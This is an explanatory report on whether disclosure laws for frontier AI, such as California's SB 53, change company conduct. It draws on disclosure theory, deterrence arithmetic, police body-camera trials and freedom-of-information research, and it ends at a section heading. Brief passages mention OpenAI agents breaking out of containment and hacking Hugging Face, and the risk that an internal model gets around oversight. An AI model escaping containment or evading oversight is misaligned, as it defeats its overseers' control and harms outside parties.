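# Does mandated visibility change how AI developers and deployers behave?

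## How a disclosure rule is supposed to change conduct

A disclosure rule requires an organisation to record, publish or report what it does, or to open its records to people who ask. "Mandated visibility" is a general name for such duties. The United States began imposing them in the 1930s on companies that sell shares, and later added food makers, chemical plants, banks and schools. Nearly all of these rules are based on the premise that people behave better when others can see what they do.

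California, New York and Illinois have built their laws on advanced AI around this idea. Each state's act requires developers, the companies that train AI models, to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The acts cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which California defines by the computing power used to train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. The Illinois act takes effect a year later, but its framework requirement starts only in January 2028, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

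SB 53 contains few safety standards of its own. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that it lets each company decide what goes in its framework, then holds the company to what it wrote. Stricter bills have mostly failed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of nine state, European and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. One such bill, California's SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The surviving laws still require more than disclosure. CSIS lists risk mitigation among the duties common to all nine schemes, and *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes how Illinois adds yearly outside audits. Those auditors check a company against its own framework.

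Governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical, according to Weil, Graham and Fung's *Targeting Transparency*. For AI, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, give a different reason, that disclosure produces evidence legislators can use to write later rules. A law could serve that purpose even if no company changed its conduct. California's attorney general and a state senator already want more than disclosure and have proposed "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

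More disclosure, better conduct and consequences for bad conduct are separate outcomes, and a law can produce one without the others. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) similarly distinguishes disclosure policies that have effects from those that are effective. In its example, a nutrition label has no effect if shoppers ignore it. If they use it to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the label has an effect but is not effective, because it does nothing to reduce heart disease, which was the law's purpose.

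### Four kinds of rule

Continuous recording, such as by police body cameras, captures conduct as it happens, whether or not anything goes wrong. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Often nobody looks at such records until there is a complaint or an accident.

Under access on request, an organization discloses records only when somebody asks for them. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives the public a right to the records of executive agencies, with exceptions including national security, privacy and trade secrets. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is an AI counterpart. It lets people ask a deployer (a company or public body that uses an AI system on or for other people) for meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions.

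When publication is compulsory, people can see the information without asking for it. Restaurants in Los Angeles County must display a hygiene grade in the window, and developers covered by SB 53 must post their safety frameworks.

The public may never see reports made to an authority. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a law firm's summary of the state-commissioned report that preceded SB 53, cites the incident registries of aviation and pharmaceuticals as models. Incident reports under SB 53 go to the California Office of Emergency Services.

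The form of disclosure determines who can react. Any passer-by can act on a restaurant grade, while a confidential report is useful only if the office that receives it reads it and has the power to act.

### The chain from act to response

For any of these rules to deter bad conduct, five conditions must hold. The act must be recorded. The record must reach someone outside the organisation. That person must understand it. Someone must then be able to penalise the organisation. And the organisation must foresee all this and act differently as a result.

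The model used here is adapted from the "action cycle", which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil developed from studies of American disclosure laws and which is central to *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009). Their 2004 version has six parts: a disclosure system, new information, the user's perception, the user's action, the discloser's perception of that action, and the discloser's response. It assumes that the information exists once the law demands it. That is a large assumption for AI, so it helps to treat recording the information as a separate step.

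The Los Angeles restaurant grades show the chain working as its designers intended. Inspectors take points off a 100-point checklist for problems such as rodent droppings and lapses in hand-washing, and the county turns the score into an A, B or C. Diners can understand the letter without training and choose to eat elsewhere, and owners know this. Fung and colleagues cite early research in which C-graded restaurants lost revenue and hygiene improved, though later researchers have disputed how much illness the grades prevented.

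Medical errors are nearly the opposite case. Some American states required hospitals to disclose them, and by 2004 Fung and colleagues judged those schemes ineffective. Many errors are never recorded, because few people are usually present and the patient, the nurse and even the doctor may not notice. It can also take an expert to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome. Patients mostly choose a hospital on their doctor's advice and from those their insurance covers, so a bad report does the hospital little harm.

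Sometimes people have the information they need but lack the power to act on it. American employers must label hazardous substances, but a worker who reads the label often cannot easily change jobs or working conditions, and the labels have had little impact. A regulator can act on the information instead. US banks have to disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender and income, and *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes how regulators can weigh those figures when a bank asks to merge with another. This gives a bank with merger plans a reason to care about its figures even if no borrower reads them.

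Some experiments suggest that this link matters. Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* reports that 11 of the 16 transparency experiments reviewed by Stephen Kosack and Archon Fung succeeded. Most involved public services in developing countries. All three experiments in which officials were willing to help worked, according to The Journalist's Resource. The one with little competition and unresponsive officials, an attempt to improve nursing in India, failed. These are very few cases, and village clinics differ greatly from AI companies, but the results are in the direction the theory predicts.

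The same questions apply to each step by which the AI laws are supposed to change conduct. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). People learned of the hack anyway, but not because SB 53 required a report.

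Checking what companies disclose is also hard. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem with rules that make developers describe their training data. An outsider who can only query a model cannot find out whether people consented to the use of their data, so a false statement about consent would probably come to light only if someone with inside knowledge complained.

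In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat developers and deployers as agents of the public whose interests can diverge from the public's. Disclosure lets the public supervise them. But a rejected loan applicant, a voter and a rival company want different information about the same algorithm, and one document is unlikely to suit all of them. Cofone and Strandburg therefore favour separate disclosures for separate audiences.

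### Deterrence, self-awareness and learning

The chain describes deterrence, in which an organisation avoids bad conduct because it expects a penalty. Visibility could also change conduct when the organisation expects no penalty.

One way a disclosure rule might change conduct is by making people more self-aware. A running camera, for example, may make people notice their own behaviour and compare it with their own standards. The psychologists Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund set out a theory of this kind in 1972, and in later experiments a mirror was often enough to produce the effect. If self-awareness is what changes the conduct of a police officer wearing a camera, the change should appear even when nobody watches the footage. It is less clear what self-awareness would mean for a company with thousands of employees.

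A disclosure rule can also work through learning, because an organisation that has to measure something may find a problem it did not know it had. SB 53, for instance, makes large developers address the risk that a model used inside the company could get around internal oversight. A developer that had never tested for this would have to start thinking about it. This effect does not depend on anyone else reading the report, so a confidential report could do as much good as a public one.

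The three explanations differ on when the benefit should fade. If it comes from deterrence, it should weaken once people realise that nobody reads the record, and if it comes from self-awareness, once they forget about the camera. A benefit that comes from what the organisation has learned can outlast the rule. A study that finds better conduct under observation usually does not show which of these caused the improvement.

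### The arithmetic of deterrence

Deterrence has a simple arithmetic, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay on crime and punishment. Let C be the cost of behaving better and L the penalty for being caught. An organisation that cares only about average gains and losses will change its conduct if

C < p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × L

Here p₁ is the chance that the act enters a record, p₂ the chance that the record leaves the organisation, p₃ the chance that someone who matters understands it, and p₄ the chance that someone then imposes the penalty. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so they can be multiplied. Because the organisation has to foresee the penalty, its behaviour depends on its own estimates of these chances, which may be wrong.

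Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 0.9 for recording, 0.5 for disclosure, 0.4 for understanding and 0.1 for the penalty. Their product is 0.018, so a penalty of 1 million dollars deters as much as a certain loss of 18,000 dollars. A company that considered only the penalty would pay for a safety test that cost 15,000 dollars but not one that cost 50,000.

| Change to the hypothetical example | Product | Equivalent certain loss |
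|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | $18,000 |
| Recording rises from 0.9 to 1 | 0.020 | $20,000 |
| Disclosure rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.036 | $36,000 |
| Understanding rises from 0.4 to 1 | 0.045 | $45,000 |
| Chance of a penalty rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.090 | $90,000 |
| Recording, disclosure and understanding all rise to 1 | 0.100 | $100,000 |

In this example, perfect recording adds almost nothing to the deterrent because recording was already good. Raising the weakest link's probability to 50 percent multiplies the deterrent by five, and perfecting all the other links together multiplies it by only slightly more. A legislature could instead leave the chain alone and raise the penalty, but the penalty would have to be about 56 million dollars to justify 1 million dollars of safety spending. SB 53 caps its fines at 1 million dollars per violation.

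Fines are not the only cost, of course. Adding reputation and conscience gives

C < (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × L) + (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × R) + S

where R is the business or goodwill that the organisation loses once people understand what it did, and S is the discomfort its own people feel about doing it. Reputation skips the last link, since customers can leave without waiting for an attorney general. If R were also 1 million dollars, it would add 180,000 to the deterrent, ten times as much as the fine. But R may be close to zero if customers have nowhere else to go or do not much care. S has no probabilities in front of it because people know what they themselves have done.

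The formula leaves out a third option besides behaving better and taking the risk. An organisation can write less down, publish only what flatters it, or change the measurement, each of which lowers one of the probabilities. If the burden of doing so is less than C, a stronger penalty may lead the organisation to conceal its conduct better without improving it.

### Why the count can rise when conduct improves

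A disclosure rule can reduce misconduct while increasing the number of recorded cases, so comparing the counts before and after the rule can give the wrong answer about whether it works. The number of recorded cases equals the number of acts times the chance of detecting each one. With 100 acts and a 10% chance of detection, 10 cases are recorded. If the rule cuts the acts to 80 but doubles the chance of detection to 20%, 16 cases are recorded, an increase of 60% even though misconduct fell by a fifth.

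This is the detection effect. In the example, the count rises whenever the chance of detection exceeds 12.5%, which a rule meant to make things visible could easily achieve. A falling count can also mislead. If only 5% of 120 acts are detected, the count is 6, so the fall may only mean that people are looking less. The usual remedy is to measure an outcome that the rule does not help to record. For restaurants, that could be hospital admissions for food poisoning instead of the violations that inspectors write down.

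Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the rule. In a randomized trial, they choose at random who is subject to the measure, for example which police officers wear cameras. With enough participants, the groups with and without the measure are alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the measure if it is unlikely to be due to chance.

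Legislatures rarely assign laws at random, so the next best method is a before-and-after comparison with a control group. Researchers measure the change among organisations that the rule covers and subtract the change over the same period among similar organisations that it does not cover. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can observe directly.

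Such comparisons are harder when companies act before disclosure begins. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first public figures on their releases, and that food companies brought out healthier products well before nutrition labels became compulsory. A study that measures change from the day a law takes effect would count those improvements in the "before" period and understate the law's effect. A control group is also hard to find in AI, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and the same laws cover most of them.

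Assigning cameras at random does not remove the detection effect either. If cameras produce more evidence of misconduct, the officers who wear them will have more misconduct on record, even in a perfectly run trial.

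## Body cameras: what happens when officers are recorded

Police body cameras are one of the few forms of mandated visibility that researchers have tested repeatedly in randomized trials. A department that is buying cameras anyway can easily assign them at random. By 2016, nearly half of general-purpose police agencies in the United States, and 80% of the largest ones, had adopted cameras, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, a report from the American Institutes for Research (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025).

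Most of the trials count uses of force and complaints from the public. Officers report their own uses of force, and an officer who knows that a camera caught a shove has more reason to report it. The trials may therefore understate any improvement in conduct.

### The trials

The first randomized trial of body cameras began in February 2012 in Rialto, California, a city of about 100,000 people, and lasted a year. All 54 of the city's frontline officers took part. Comparing 27 officers with cameras to 27 without could have detected only a very large effect, so the researchers randomly assigned shifts instead of officers. Officers wore cameras on 489 shifts and went without them on 499.

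Officers used force 8 times on the camera shifts and 17 times on the others. With so few incidents, the true rate without cameras could plausibly be anything from slightly below the rate with them to nearly five times as high. The difference was statistically significant (too large to put down easily to chance) only when the researchers divided the incidents by the number of contacts with the public. Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it, but two of those 3 came from camera shifts. The trial still became famous, and a federal judge cited it in a 2013 ruling against the New York police over stop and search (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016, *Contagious Accountability*).

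Eight police departments in the United Kingdom and the United States then ran ten trials of the same design, with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. Officers had to keep the camera on throughout camera shifts and tell people that it was recording. Averaged over the ten trials, cameras had no effect on the use of force, according to *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (2016). Officers with cameras also reported more assaults on themselves. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programmes, puts the increase in assaults per 1,000 arrests at 14%. Part of the increase may be better reporting, since an officer with footage can prove an assault that would otherwise be one person's word against another's.

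Washington, DC, randomly assigned body cameras to individual officers rather than to shifts. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock report on 2,224 officers, of whom 1,189 received cameras and 1,035 did not. They followed each police district for at least seven months. They published their analysis plan before they had the outcome data, which made it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

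The officers with cameras used force 74 more times per 1,000 officers a year than those without. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, was 87, so the data are consistent with anything from about 97 fewer uses of force to 245 more. The officers with cameras also received 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41. Neither difference is statistically significant, nor is any other the researchers measured, from traffic tickets to officer injuries.

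If cameras improved both conduct and reporting, serious force might fall while reports of minor force rose, and the total could hide the improvement. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) therefore counted serious force, such as gunshots and broken bones, separately from the rest (*Supplementary Materials*). They found no significant change in either. They could not observe force that officers never reported, but they thought it implausible that cameras had a large effect on unreported force and almost none on reported force.

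The largest reduction comes from the southern Brazilian state of Santa Catarina. In *Monitoring Technology*, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2025) report a three-month experiment in 2018 with the state's military police, who do its ordinary patrolling. They randomly assigned cameras to 150 officers and kept 295 as controls. They then compared dispatches where at least one officer had been assigned a camera with dispatches where none had. Officers reported using force at 0.69% of dispatches without an assigned camera and 0.26% of those with one, a 61.2% reduction.

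This large percentage reduction comes from a small number of events. The comparison covers 13,274 dispatches, about 58% of them with a camera, so the rates imply that officers used force in roughly 40 dispatches in the control group and 20 in the camera group. Given the standard error, the true reduction could be as small as 17%. Handcuffing and arrests, which are far more common than force, fell by only 5.9%, a change that was not statistically significant.

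The cameras also changed what officers wrote down. Reports of domestic violence rose by 69%, from 1.6% of dispatches to about 2.8%. Barbosa and colleagues think this happened because officers became more diligent about recording domestic violence, especially as footage can help a prosecution, and not because cameras caused more of it.

### Discretion over when to record

The best-known explanation for the mixed results is that officers in some places could choose when to switch the camera on. A later analysis of the ten-site trials, by the same researchers, grouped the sites by how well officers had followed the rules. At the three sites where officers recorded everything as instructed, they used force 37% less on camera shifts than on shifts without cameras. At three sites where officers on camera shifts chose when to record, they used force 71% more on those shifts. At the remaining four,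 where officers ignored the rules on both kinds of shift, cameras made no difference.

The researchers suggested that an officer who turns on a camera in the middle of an argument may inflame it. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers did not randomly assign departments to follow the rules, so those that did may differ from the others in many other ways. Two of the three sites that followed the rules had only 22 and 23 officers in the trial.

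The measure is also a problem, because the researchers divided uses of force by arrests, and cameras may change how many arrests officers make. If officers with cameras made fewer arrests but used force just as often, the rate per arrest would rise. Yokum and colleagues avoided such ratios for this reason and counted incidents per officer. Rialto's significant result depends on a similar ratio, which divides by contacts with the public.

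Washington is a good test of the theory because its officers had little choice about recording. Department policy required them to start recording as soon as a call came in, or at the beginning of any action they initiated. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for officers in the control group, some of whom had obtained cameras anyway. On 98% of days in 2016, there was at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. A large police department is unlikely to get much closer to full recording, yet officers' use of force did not fall.

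In Santa Catarina, by contrast, officers recorded only 24% of the dispatches at which somebody had a camera. The rules required recording only when officers dealt with a member of the public, which they did at perhaps half of dispatches, so they probably still recorded less than half of what they should have. Yet this trial found a large effect, while the trial with almost complete recording found none, which is the opposite of what the discretion theory predicts.

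Within Santa Catarina, the results fit the theory a little better. Junior officers recorded 25% of their camera dispatches and senior officers 19%, and force fell significantly only when a junior officer wore the camera. But too few dispatches had a camera on a senior officer alone to establish a difference between the ranks. Discretion may well matter, but it does not explain why results differed so much between Washington and Santa Catarina.

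### Spillover between officers

Barbosa and colleagues argue that earlier trials missed a real effect because they compared officers with cameras to officers without them. Police often answer calls in pairs or larger groups, so one officer's camera also films colleagues who don't have one. The trials still treat those colleagues as unobserved, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should.

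They tested the argument by analysing their own data in the older ways. When they compared officers with and without cameras, the reduction shrank from 61.2% to 26.5%. On two randomly chosen days a week, all the cameras stayed in the armoury. Comparing ordinary days with these "blackout" days gave a reduction of about 16%, which was not statistically significant.

So the design of a trial clearly matters. But spillover at the scene seems too small to account for all of the shrinkage. Suppose that a camera cuts force by 61.2% at the dispatches where it is present and has no effect anywhere else. Set the rate of force without a camera at 100, so that the rate with one is 38.8. On ordinary days about 58% of dispatches had a camera, so the average for those days should be

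0.42 × 100 + 0.58 × 38.8 ≈ 64.5

That is about 35% below the rate on a blackout day, whereas Barbosa and colleagues found a difference of 16%. For the comparison between officers, if those without cameras also had a colleague's camera present at 58% of their dispatches, which is probably too high, their rate would also be 64.5. The rate for officers with cameras, 38.8, would be 40% lower.

| Comparison in Santa Catarina | Reduction found | Reduction expected from spillover at the scene alone |
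|---|---|---|
| Dispatches with and without a camera | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Officers with and without a camera | 26.5% | At least 40% |
| Ordinary days and blackout days | About 16% | About 35% |

The remaining gap could be due to chance, because there were only about 60 dispatches with force and 24 blackout days. But chance could equally have inflated the 61.2%. The true effect may lie in between, which would make Santa Catarina less of an outlier.

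The same calculation can be applied to Washington, where about a third of calls drew only officers without cameras, a third drew only officers with them, and a third drew both. Officers without cameras therefore had one nearby at roughly half of their calls. Despite this overlap, if cameras had cut force by as much as Barbosa and colleagues estimate, officers with cameras should have used about 44% less force than those without. Yokum and colleagues found that they used slightly more. Spillover at the scene could have hidden a modest effect in Washington, but probably not one as large as the Brazilian estimate.

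Spillover could also work through habit. In Rialto, total uses of force fell from 60–70 a year to 25, with declines on shifts both with and without cameras. Ariel and colleagues believe that officers learn from the camera how to behave and keep doing so when it is off, and that the change spreads through the department. They call this "contagious accountability". If they are right, any trial that compares officers within one department will underestimate the effect of cameras, because the control group improves too.

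Yokum and colleagues compared force and complaints before and after the cameras arrived in Washington and saw no change among either the officers with cameras or the controls. If good habits had spread from one group to the other, both should have improved.

On the blackout days in Santa Catarina, there was no detectable difference in force between dispatches with officers from the camera group and other dispatches. The improvement in those officers' paperwork partly persisted. This suggests that they had learned to write better reports, but that the reduction in force came from deterrence or self-awareness rather than a lasting habit.

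### Baseline violence, bystanders' cameras and supervisors

Cameras can prevent only force that officers would otherwise have used, so they should prevent more where force is common. In Santa Catarina, an index of force, arrests and charges of resisting the police fell nearly five times as much, in absolute terms, in areas with above-average force before the trial as in the rest. But if force is five times as common in one area as in another, the same percentage reduction will prevent five times as many incidents there. The finding therefore shows where cameras do the most good, but not that officers in violent areas respond more strongly to them.

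The type of call also seems to matter. The Brazilian reduction came mostly from calls that the dispatcher had classed as low-risk, with no weapon, injury or suspect at the scene. Perhaps a camera can stop an ordinary argument from escalating but has little influence once a fight has started. But high-risk calls made up only 12% of the total, too few to establish that the effect on them was different. Baseline violence doesn't explain much within Washington either, because the effect was small and insignificant in all seven districts, even though they differed greatly in how often officers used force.

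Washington's officers may already have felt watched, since residents often film the police on their phones and the city has many fixed security cameras. Body cameras might therefore add little. Yokum and colleagues looked at force used at night, when fewer other cameras are around, and again found no effect. They had not planned this check in advance, and bystanders can still film at night. Even so, the result does not support the idea that bystanders' cameras had already changed officers' behavior.

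Who watches the footage may matter more than any of this. Supervisors in Santa Catarina reviewed videos without waiting for a complaint and used them in training and in assessing operations, so officers could expect a superior to see what they had done. Strict controls kept nearly all of the footage from the public, so fear of news coverage does not explain the change in their conduct. Junior officers, whose careers depend most on their superiors' opinion, accounted for most of the improvement. Barbosa and colleagues conclude that other police forces may need similarly strong supervision to get similar results.

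This explanation is still a guess, because none of these trials randomly assigned the review of footage. Doing so would mean giving every officer a camera and telling only some of them that a supervisor would watch. The explanation is appealing because it includes someone who looks at the footage and can act on it, which a camera alone does not provide.

### The pooled evidence

Early reviews of the research tended to find that cameras reduced force, but the evidence became less encouraging as more trials came in. One possible reason is that the first departments to adopt cameras were not typical.

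In 2020 Cynthia Lum and colleagues published a review of 30 studies, with 116 estimates of effects, for the Campbell Collaboration, an organisation that commissions systematic reviews of social policy. Twenty-six of the studies measured officers' use of force, and together they show no statistically significant change, according to CrimeSolutions. The same is true of arrests, assaults on officers and how often officers start stops or searches on their own initiative. The last result is reassuring because critics had worried that officers with cameras would avoid work to stay out of trouble.

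Jefferys and colleagues pooled 18 American studies of attempts to reduce police force, of which 10 concerned cameras and most of the rest training. On average, force was 11% lower with the reform and complaints were 18% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers estimate that a new study of a similar reform could find anything from 35% less force to 22% more. Most of the trials above fall within that range.

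In the two studies where officers volunteered, force and complaints together fell by 31%. In the ten studies where participation was mandatory, they fell by 8%, with a margin of error from a 27% fall to a 16% rise. (The report's summary puts the mandatory figure at 0.1%, apparently by mistake.) Both volunteer studies were randomized trials, so their comparisons of officers with and without cameras are fair, but the results apply only to officers willing to try a camera.

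If cameras work better when officers volunteer to wear them, that would be discouraging for a legislature, since a law applies mostly to people who did not volunteer. But the evidence is thin, because only two trials were voluntary and the difference between the voluntary and mandatory results is not statistically significant. Volunteers may follow the recording rules more closely, or may already want to improve. The two voluntary trials may also have taken place in departments where cameras would have worked anyway.

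### What a fall in complaints means

The most dramatic results in this field are for complaints against officers. Ariel and colleagues collected complaint figures from seven trial sites, including Rialto. The public made 1,539 complaints at these sites in the year before the trials, compared with an annual rate of 113 during them, a fall of 93%.

Yet officers drew nearly as many complaints on shifts with cameras (27) as on shifts without (30). Ariel and colleagues attribute the similarity to contagious accountability and say they struggle to think of another cause for so large a fall in complaints. But a change in how the departments received or counted complaints would produce the same pattern, as would publicity about the new cameras if it made people think differently about complaining. These explanations can't be distinguished without a comparison group of departments that did not adopt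 cameras. In Washington, where Yokum and colleagues counted complaints both to the police and to an independent office, cameras did not reduce complaints.

Even if cameras were known to have caused a fall in complaints, the fall would be hard to interpret. Complaints would halve if officers gave half as many people cause to complain, but they would also halve if officers behaved the same and people with cause to complain became half as likely to do so.

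Cameras may reduce complaints by deterring people from inventing accusations. They may also deter people with genuine grievances, for example because the video also shows them shouting or because they assume that the police will control what investigators see. But cameras could encourage complaints by giving people evidence for a story that nobody would otherwise believe. Ariel and colleagues point out that a high number of complaints can be a good sign if it means that the public still expects the system to respond.

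Investigators' decisions on complaints are more informative than the total number of complaints. If cameras only discouraged false accusations, rejected complaints should fall and upheld complaints should stay about the same. If officers behaved better, upheld complaints should fall too, unless the footage made misconduct so much easier to prove that more of the remaining complaints succeeded. Ariel and colleagues had only totals, but Yokum and colleagues had the outcomes of complaints, including a separate count of cases that investigators closed for lack of evidence, where footage should help most. Yokum and colleagues found no significant change in any of these outcomes.

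### Making the camera more noticeable

*Behind the yellow sticker* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2024) reports that police officers in Miami Beach used force more often when their body cameras were more noticeable. The six-month trial tested the idea that if awareness of being filmed improves behaviour, a more noticeable camera should work better. Some officers' cameras had yellow stickers and the words "VIDEO & AUDIO", while other officers wore cameras without stickers. Neither group had to announce that they were recording. The increase in force was greatest in encounters that the police had started.

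The result counts against the self-awareness theory but does not refute it. All the officers knew they had a camera on, so the stickers mainly changed what the public noticed. A person stopped on an officer's own initiative may feel accused, and a bright reminder of the camera could make that worse. Assaraf and colleagues suggest officers need to explain the camera to people. Ariel and colleagues likewise believe the spoken warning was essential to their results, because it reminds both sides of the rules. But the ten-site trials also used a spoken warning, and on average they found no reduction in force.

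*Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Miami Beach trial, examined footage of all 48 recorded encounters that ended in force. The researchers checked whether officers had treated people with respect, let them speak, acted neutrally and shown good motives. Officers with and without stickers did so to a similar extent, but those with stickers had more opportunities to calm things down in this way and did not take them. The researchers think this helps to explain the extra force. This explanation is tentative because they watched only encounters that ended in force. Officers with stickers may have missed just as many opportunities in encounters that ended peacefully.

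### From police officers to AI companies

An AI developer has far more control over its record than a police officer who can switch off a camera during part of an encounter. The developer can decide which tests to run, when to run them and who writes them up, and SB 53 preserves much of that freedom. The ten-site trials give some reason to fix in advance what a company must record and when. Automatic logging, as under the EU's AI Act, removes the choice of whether to record, at least for events that the system can log. But it may not change behavior much, since officers in Washington recorded nearly everything and behaved no differently.

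Who keeps the record also matters. Patrol officers in Santa Catarina had superiors who could watch the footage and affect their careers. Engineers at an AI developer are in much the same position, as are benefits officials whose employer, a deployer, logs how staff use an AI system. But the company as a whole has no superior and keeps the evidence of its own conduct, so only someone outside it can review that evidence and impose consequences. The Santa Catarina trial is therefore better evidence about companies monitoring their own staff than about laws that make companies report on themselves.

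Baseline conduct should matter in AI for the same reason as in policing. A law that requires a company to publish safety test results will not improve its testing if it already tests thoroughly. The largest gains should come from careless companies, so a study of the most careful ones might find no effect even if the law worked well elsewhere. Officers who volunteer to wear cameras may also respond differently from those required to wear them, and the same could be true of companies. Those that choose to be transparent are probably the most willing to act on what they find, so their experience may be a poor guide to how others will respond to a legal duty.

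Other parts of the police evidence do not transfer to AI developers. An officer may decide to use force within seconds, and a camera might help just by making the officer pause. A decision to release an AI model can take months and involve engineers, managers and lawyers. They have time to consider penalties, which ought to make deterrence work better than it does on a patrol officer in a struggle, but they also have time to think about how the record will look and write it accordingly. A body camera might also calm or anger the person facing the officer, and a release decision has no equivalent of that person.

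Testing the AI laws in the same way would be very difficult. Rialto randomly assigned 988 shifts and recorded only 25 uses of force. There are far fewer frontier developers than shifts, and the disasters that SB 53 is meant to prevent are hopefully much rarer than uses of force. Deployers are easier to study because many of them make thousands of similar decisions. A benefits agency whose staff use an AI system to process claims could randomly choose some staff and tell them that a supervisor will review their claims. It could then compare how many claims each group got wrong, as long as it checked both groups equally thoroughly.

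## Freedom-of-information laws: what happens when files can be requested

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask to see records held by a public body. Officials write most of these records themselves, whereas police officers in Washington had little say over what their body cameras recorded. The public body must normally reply by a deadline. It can withhold exempt material, but anyone refused can usually appeal to a senior official, an independent commissioner or a court.

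Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2025), in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency*, report that 119 countries have freedom-of-information laws. The rules vary widely even within the United States. In 2024, eight states required an answer to most requests within three days, while twelve set no deadline. In one survey, the average fee was $2 in Washington state and $431 in Idaho.

An official writing an email does not know whether anyone will ever request it, whereas a company under a publication requirement knows which document people will read and can write it with them in mind. Most files stay unread, but officials cannot predict which ones. In principle, this uncertainty makes them careful about everything they write, but it also gives them a reason to keep awkward matters out of the files altogether.

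### Corruption convictions in American states

The best-known evidence that these laws improve conduct comes from American states that replaced a weak law with a strong one. Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as disinfectant*, compared how often state and local officials were convicted of corruption before and after the switch. Twelve states switched during the study period, from New Hampshire in 1987 to Pennsylvania in 2003, according to CT by the Numbers' *Strong Freedom-of-Information Laws Reduce Government Corruption About 20 Percent, Study Finds* (2014).

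Convictions are an awkward measure of corruption because a strong freedom-of-information law may both deter corruption and expose more of it. Cordis and Warren believe earlier researchers found little effect because they did not separate deterrence from detection.

Cordis and Warren use timing to separate better detection from a fall in corruption. Detection can improve soon after a law opens the files, but officials need time to change their habits. Conviction rates roughly doubled after the laws changed, which Cordis and Warren attribute to better detection. The rates then declined over the following years, by an amount consistent with officials committing about 20% fewer corrupt acts. If a state had 100 convictions before the change, it would have about 200 soon afterwards and 160 later.

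Conviction rates did not change for federal officials, whom state laws do not cover, so a general crackdown on corruption is an unlikely explanation. Among officials the laws do cover, the changes were larger in states with more intense media coverage and in states whose laws included strong penalties for officials who broke them. Both results fit the idea that disclosure works only if someone reads the record and someone can impose consequences.

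The 20% figure is uncertain. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant* (2016), a review of the research, calls the rise in convictions in states that strengthened their laws only weakly statistically significant. It adds that states may pass strong laws because of a corruption scandal. Since prosecutions take years, convictions would then rise after the new law even if the law had no effect. The comparison with federal officials does not rule this out, because a scandal in a state government may not involve federal officials.

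The later decline has other possible explanations. Prosecutors may have worked through a backlog of old cases that the newly opened files brought to light. Or officials may have become better at hiding corruption, for example by writing less down, which would lower convictions without reducing corruption.

### Perceived corruption across countries

Studies that compare countries mostly rely on international indexes of perceived corruption, and their results conflict. Global Anticorruption Blog describes one study of 128 countries between 1984 and 2003 that found no overall link between adopting a law and later changes in perceived corruption, but found a rise among developing countries. Another study found that perceived corruption rose more generally, mainly in the first four years after adoption. A 2011 report for Norway's aid agency found an improvement instead, but it adjusted for only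 one other difference between countries, their level of human development.

The Student Press Law Center's *Are governments with stronger FOI laws also more corrupt* (2013) describes a study of 168 countries by Edson Tandoc. Countries with long-established freedom-of-information laws tended to have less perceived corruption, while those that enforced their laws rigorously tended to have more.

Perceptions of corruption may worsen in a law's first few years partly because they follow the news. A law that exposes a bribe makes the country look more corrupt, even if the bribe is old and officials have since become more careful. Causation may also run the other way, since governments often adopt or strengthen these laws in response to scandals, as the United States did in 1974 after Watergate. Countries with very old laws may also have had relatively little corruption to begin with.

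A law's effect may also depend on who can use it. In *Governments in the spotlight*, Žuffová (2020) compared countries and found that the effect of freedom-of-information laws on corruption depended on media freedom. The study also found that fair elections, independent courts and economic development mattered far more than access to information. An average effect across countries with free and censored newspapers may therefore be inaccurate for both groups.

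### Refusals and delays

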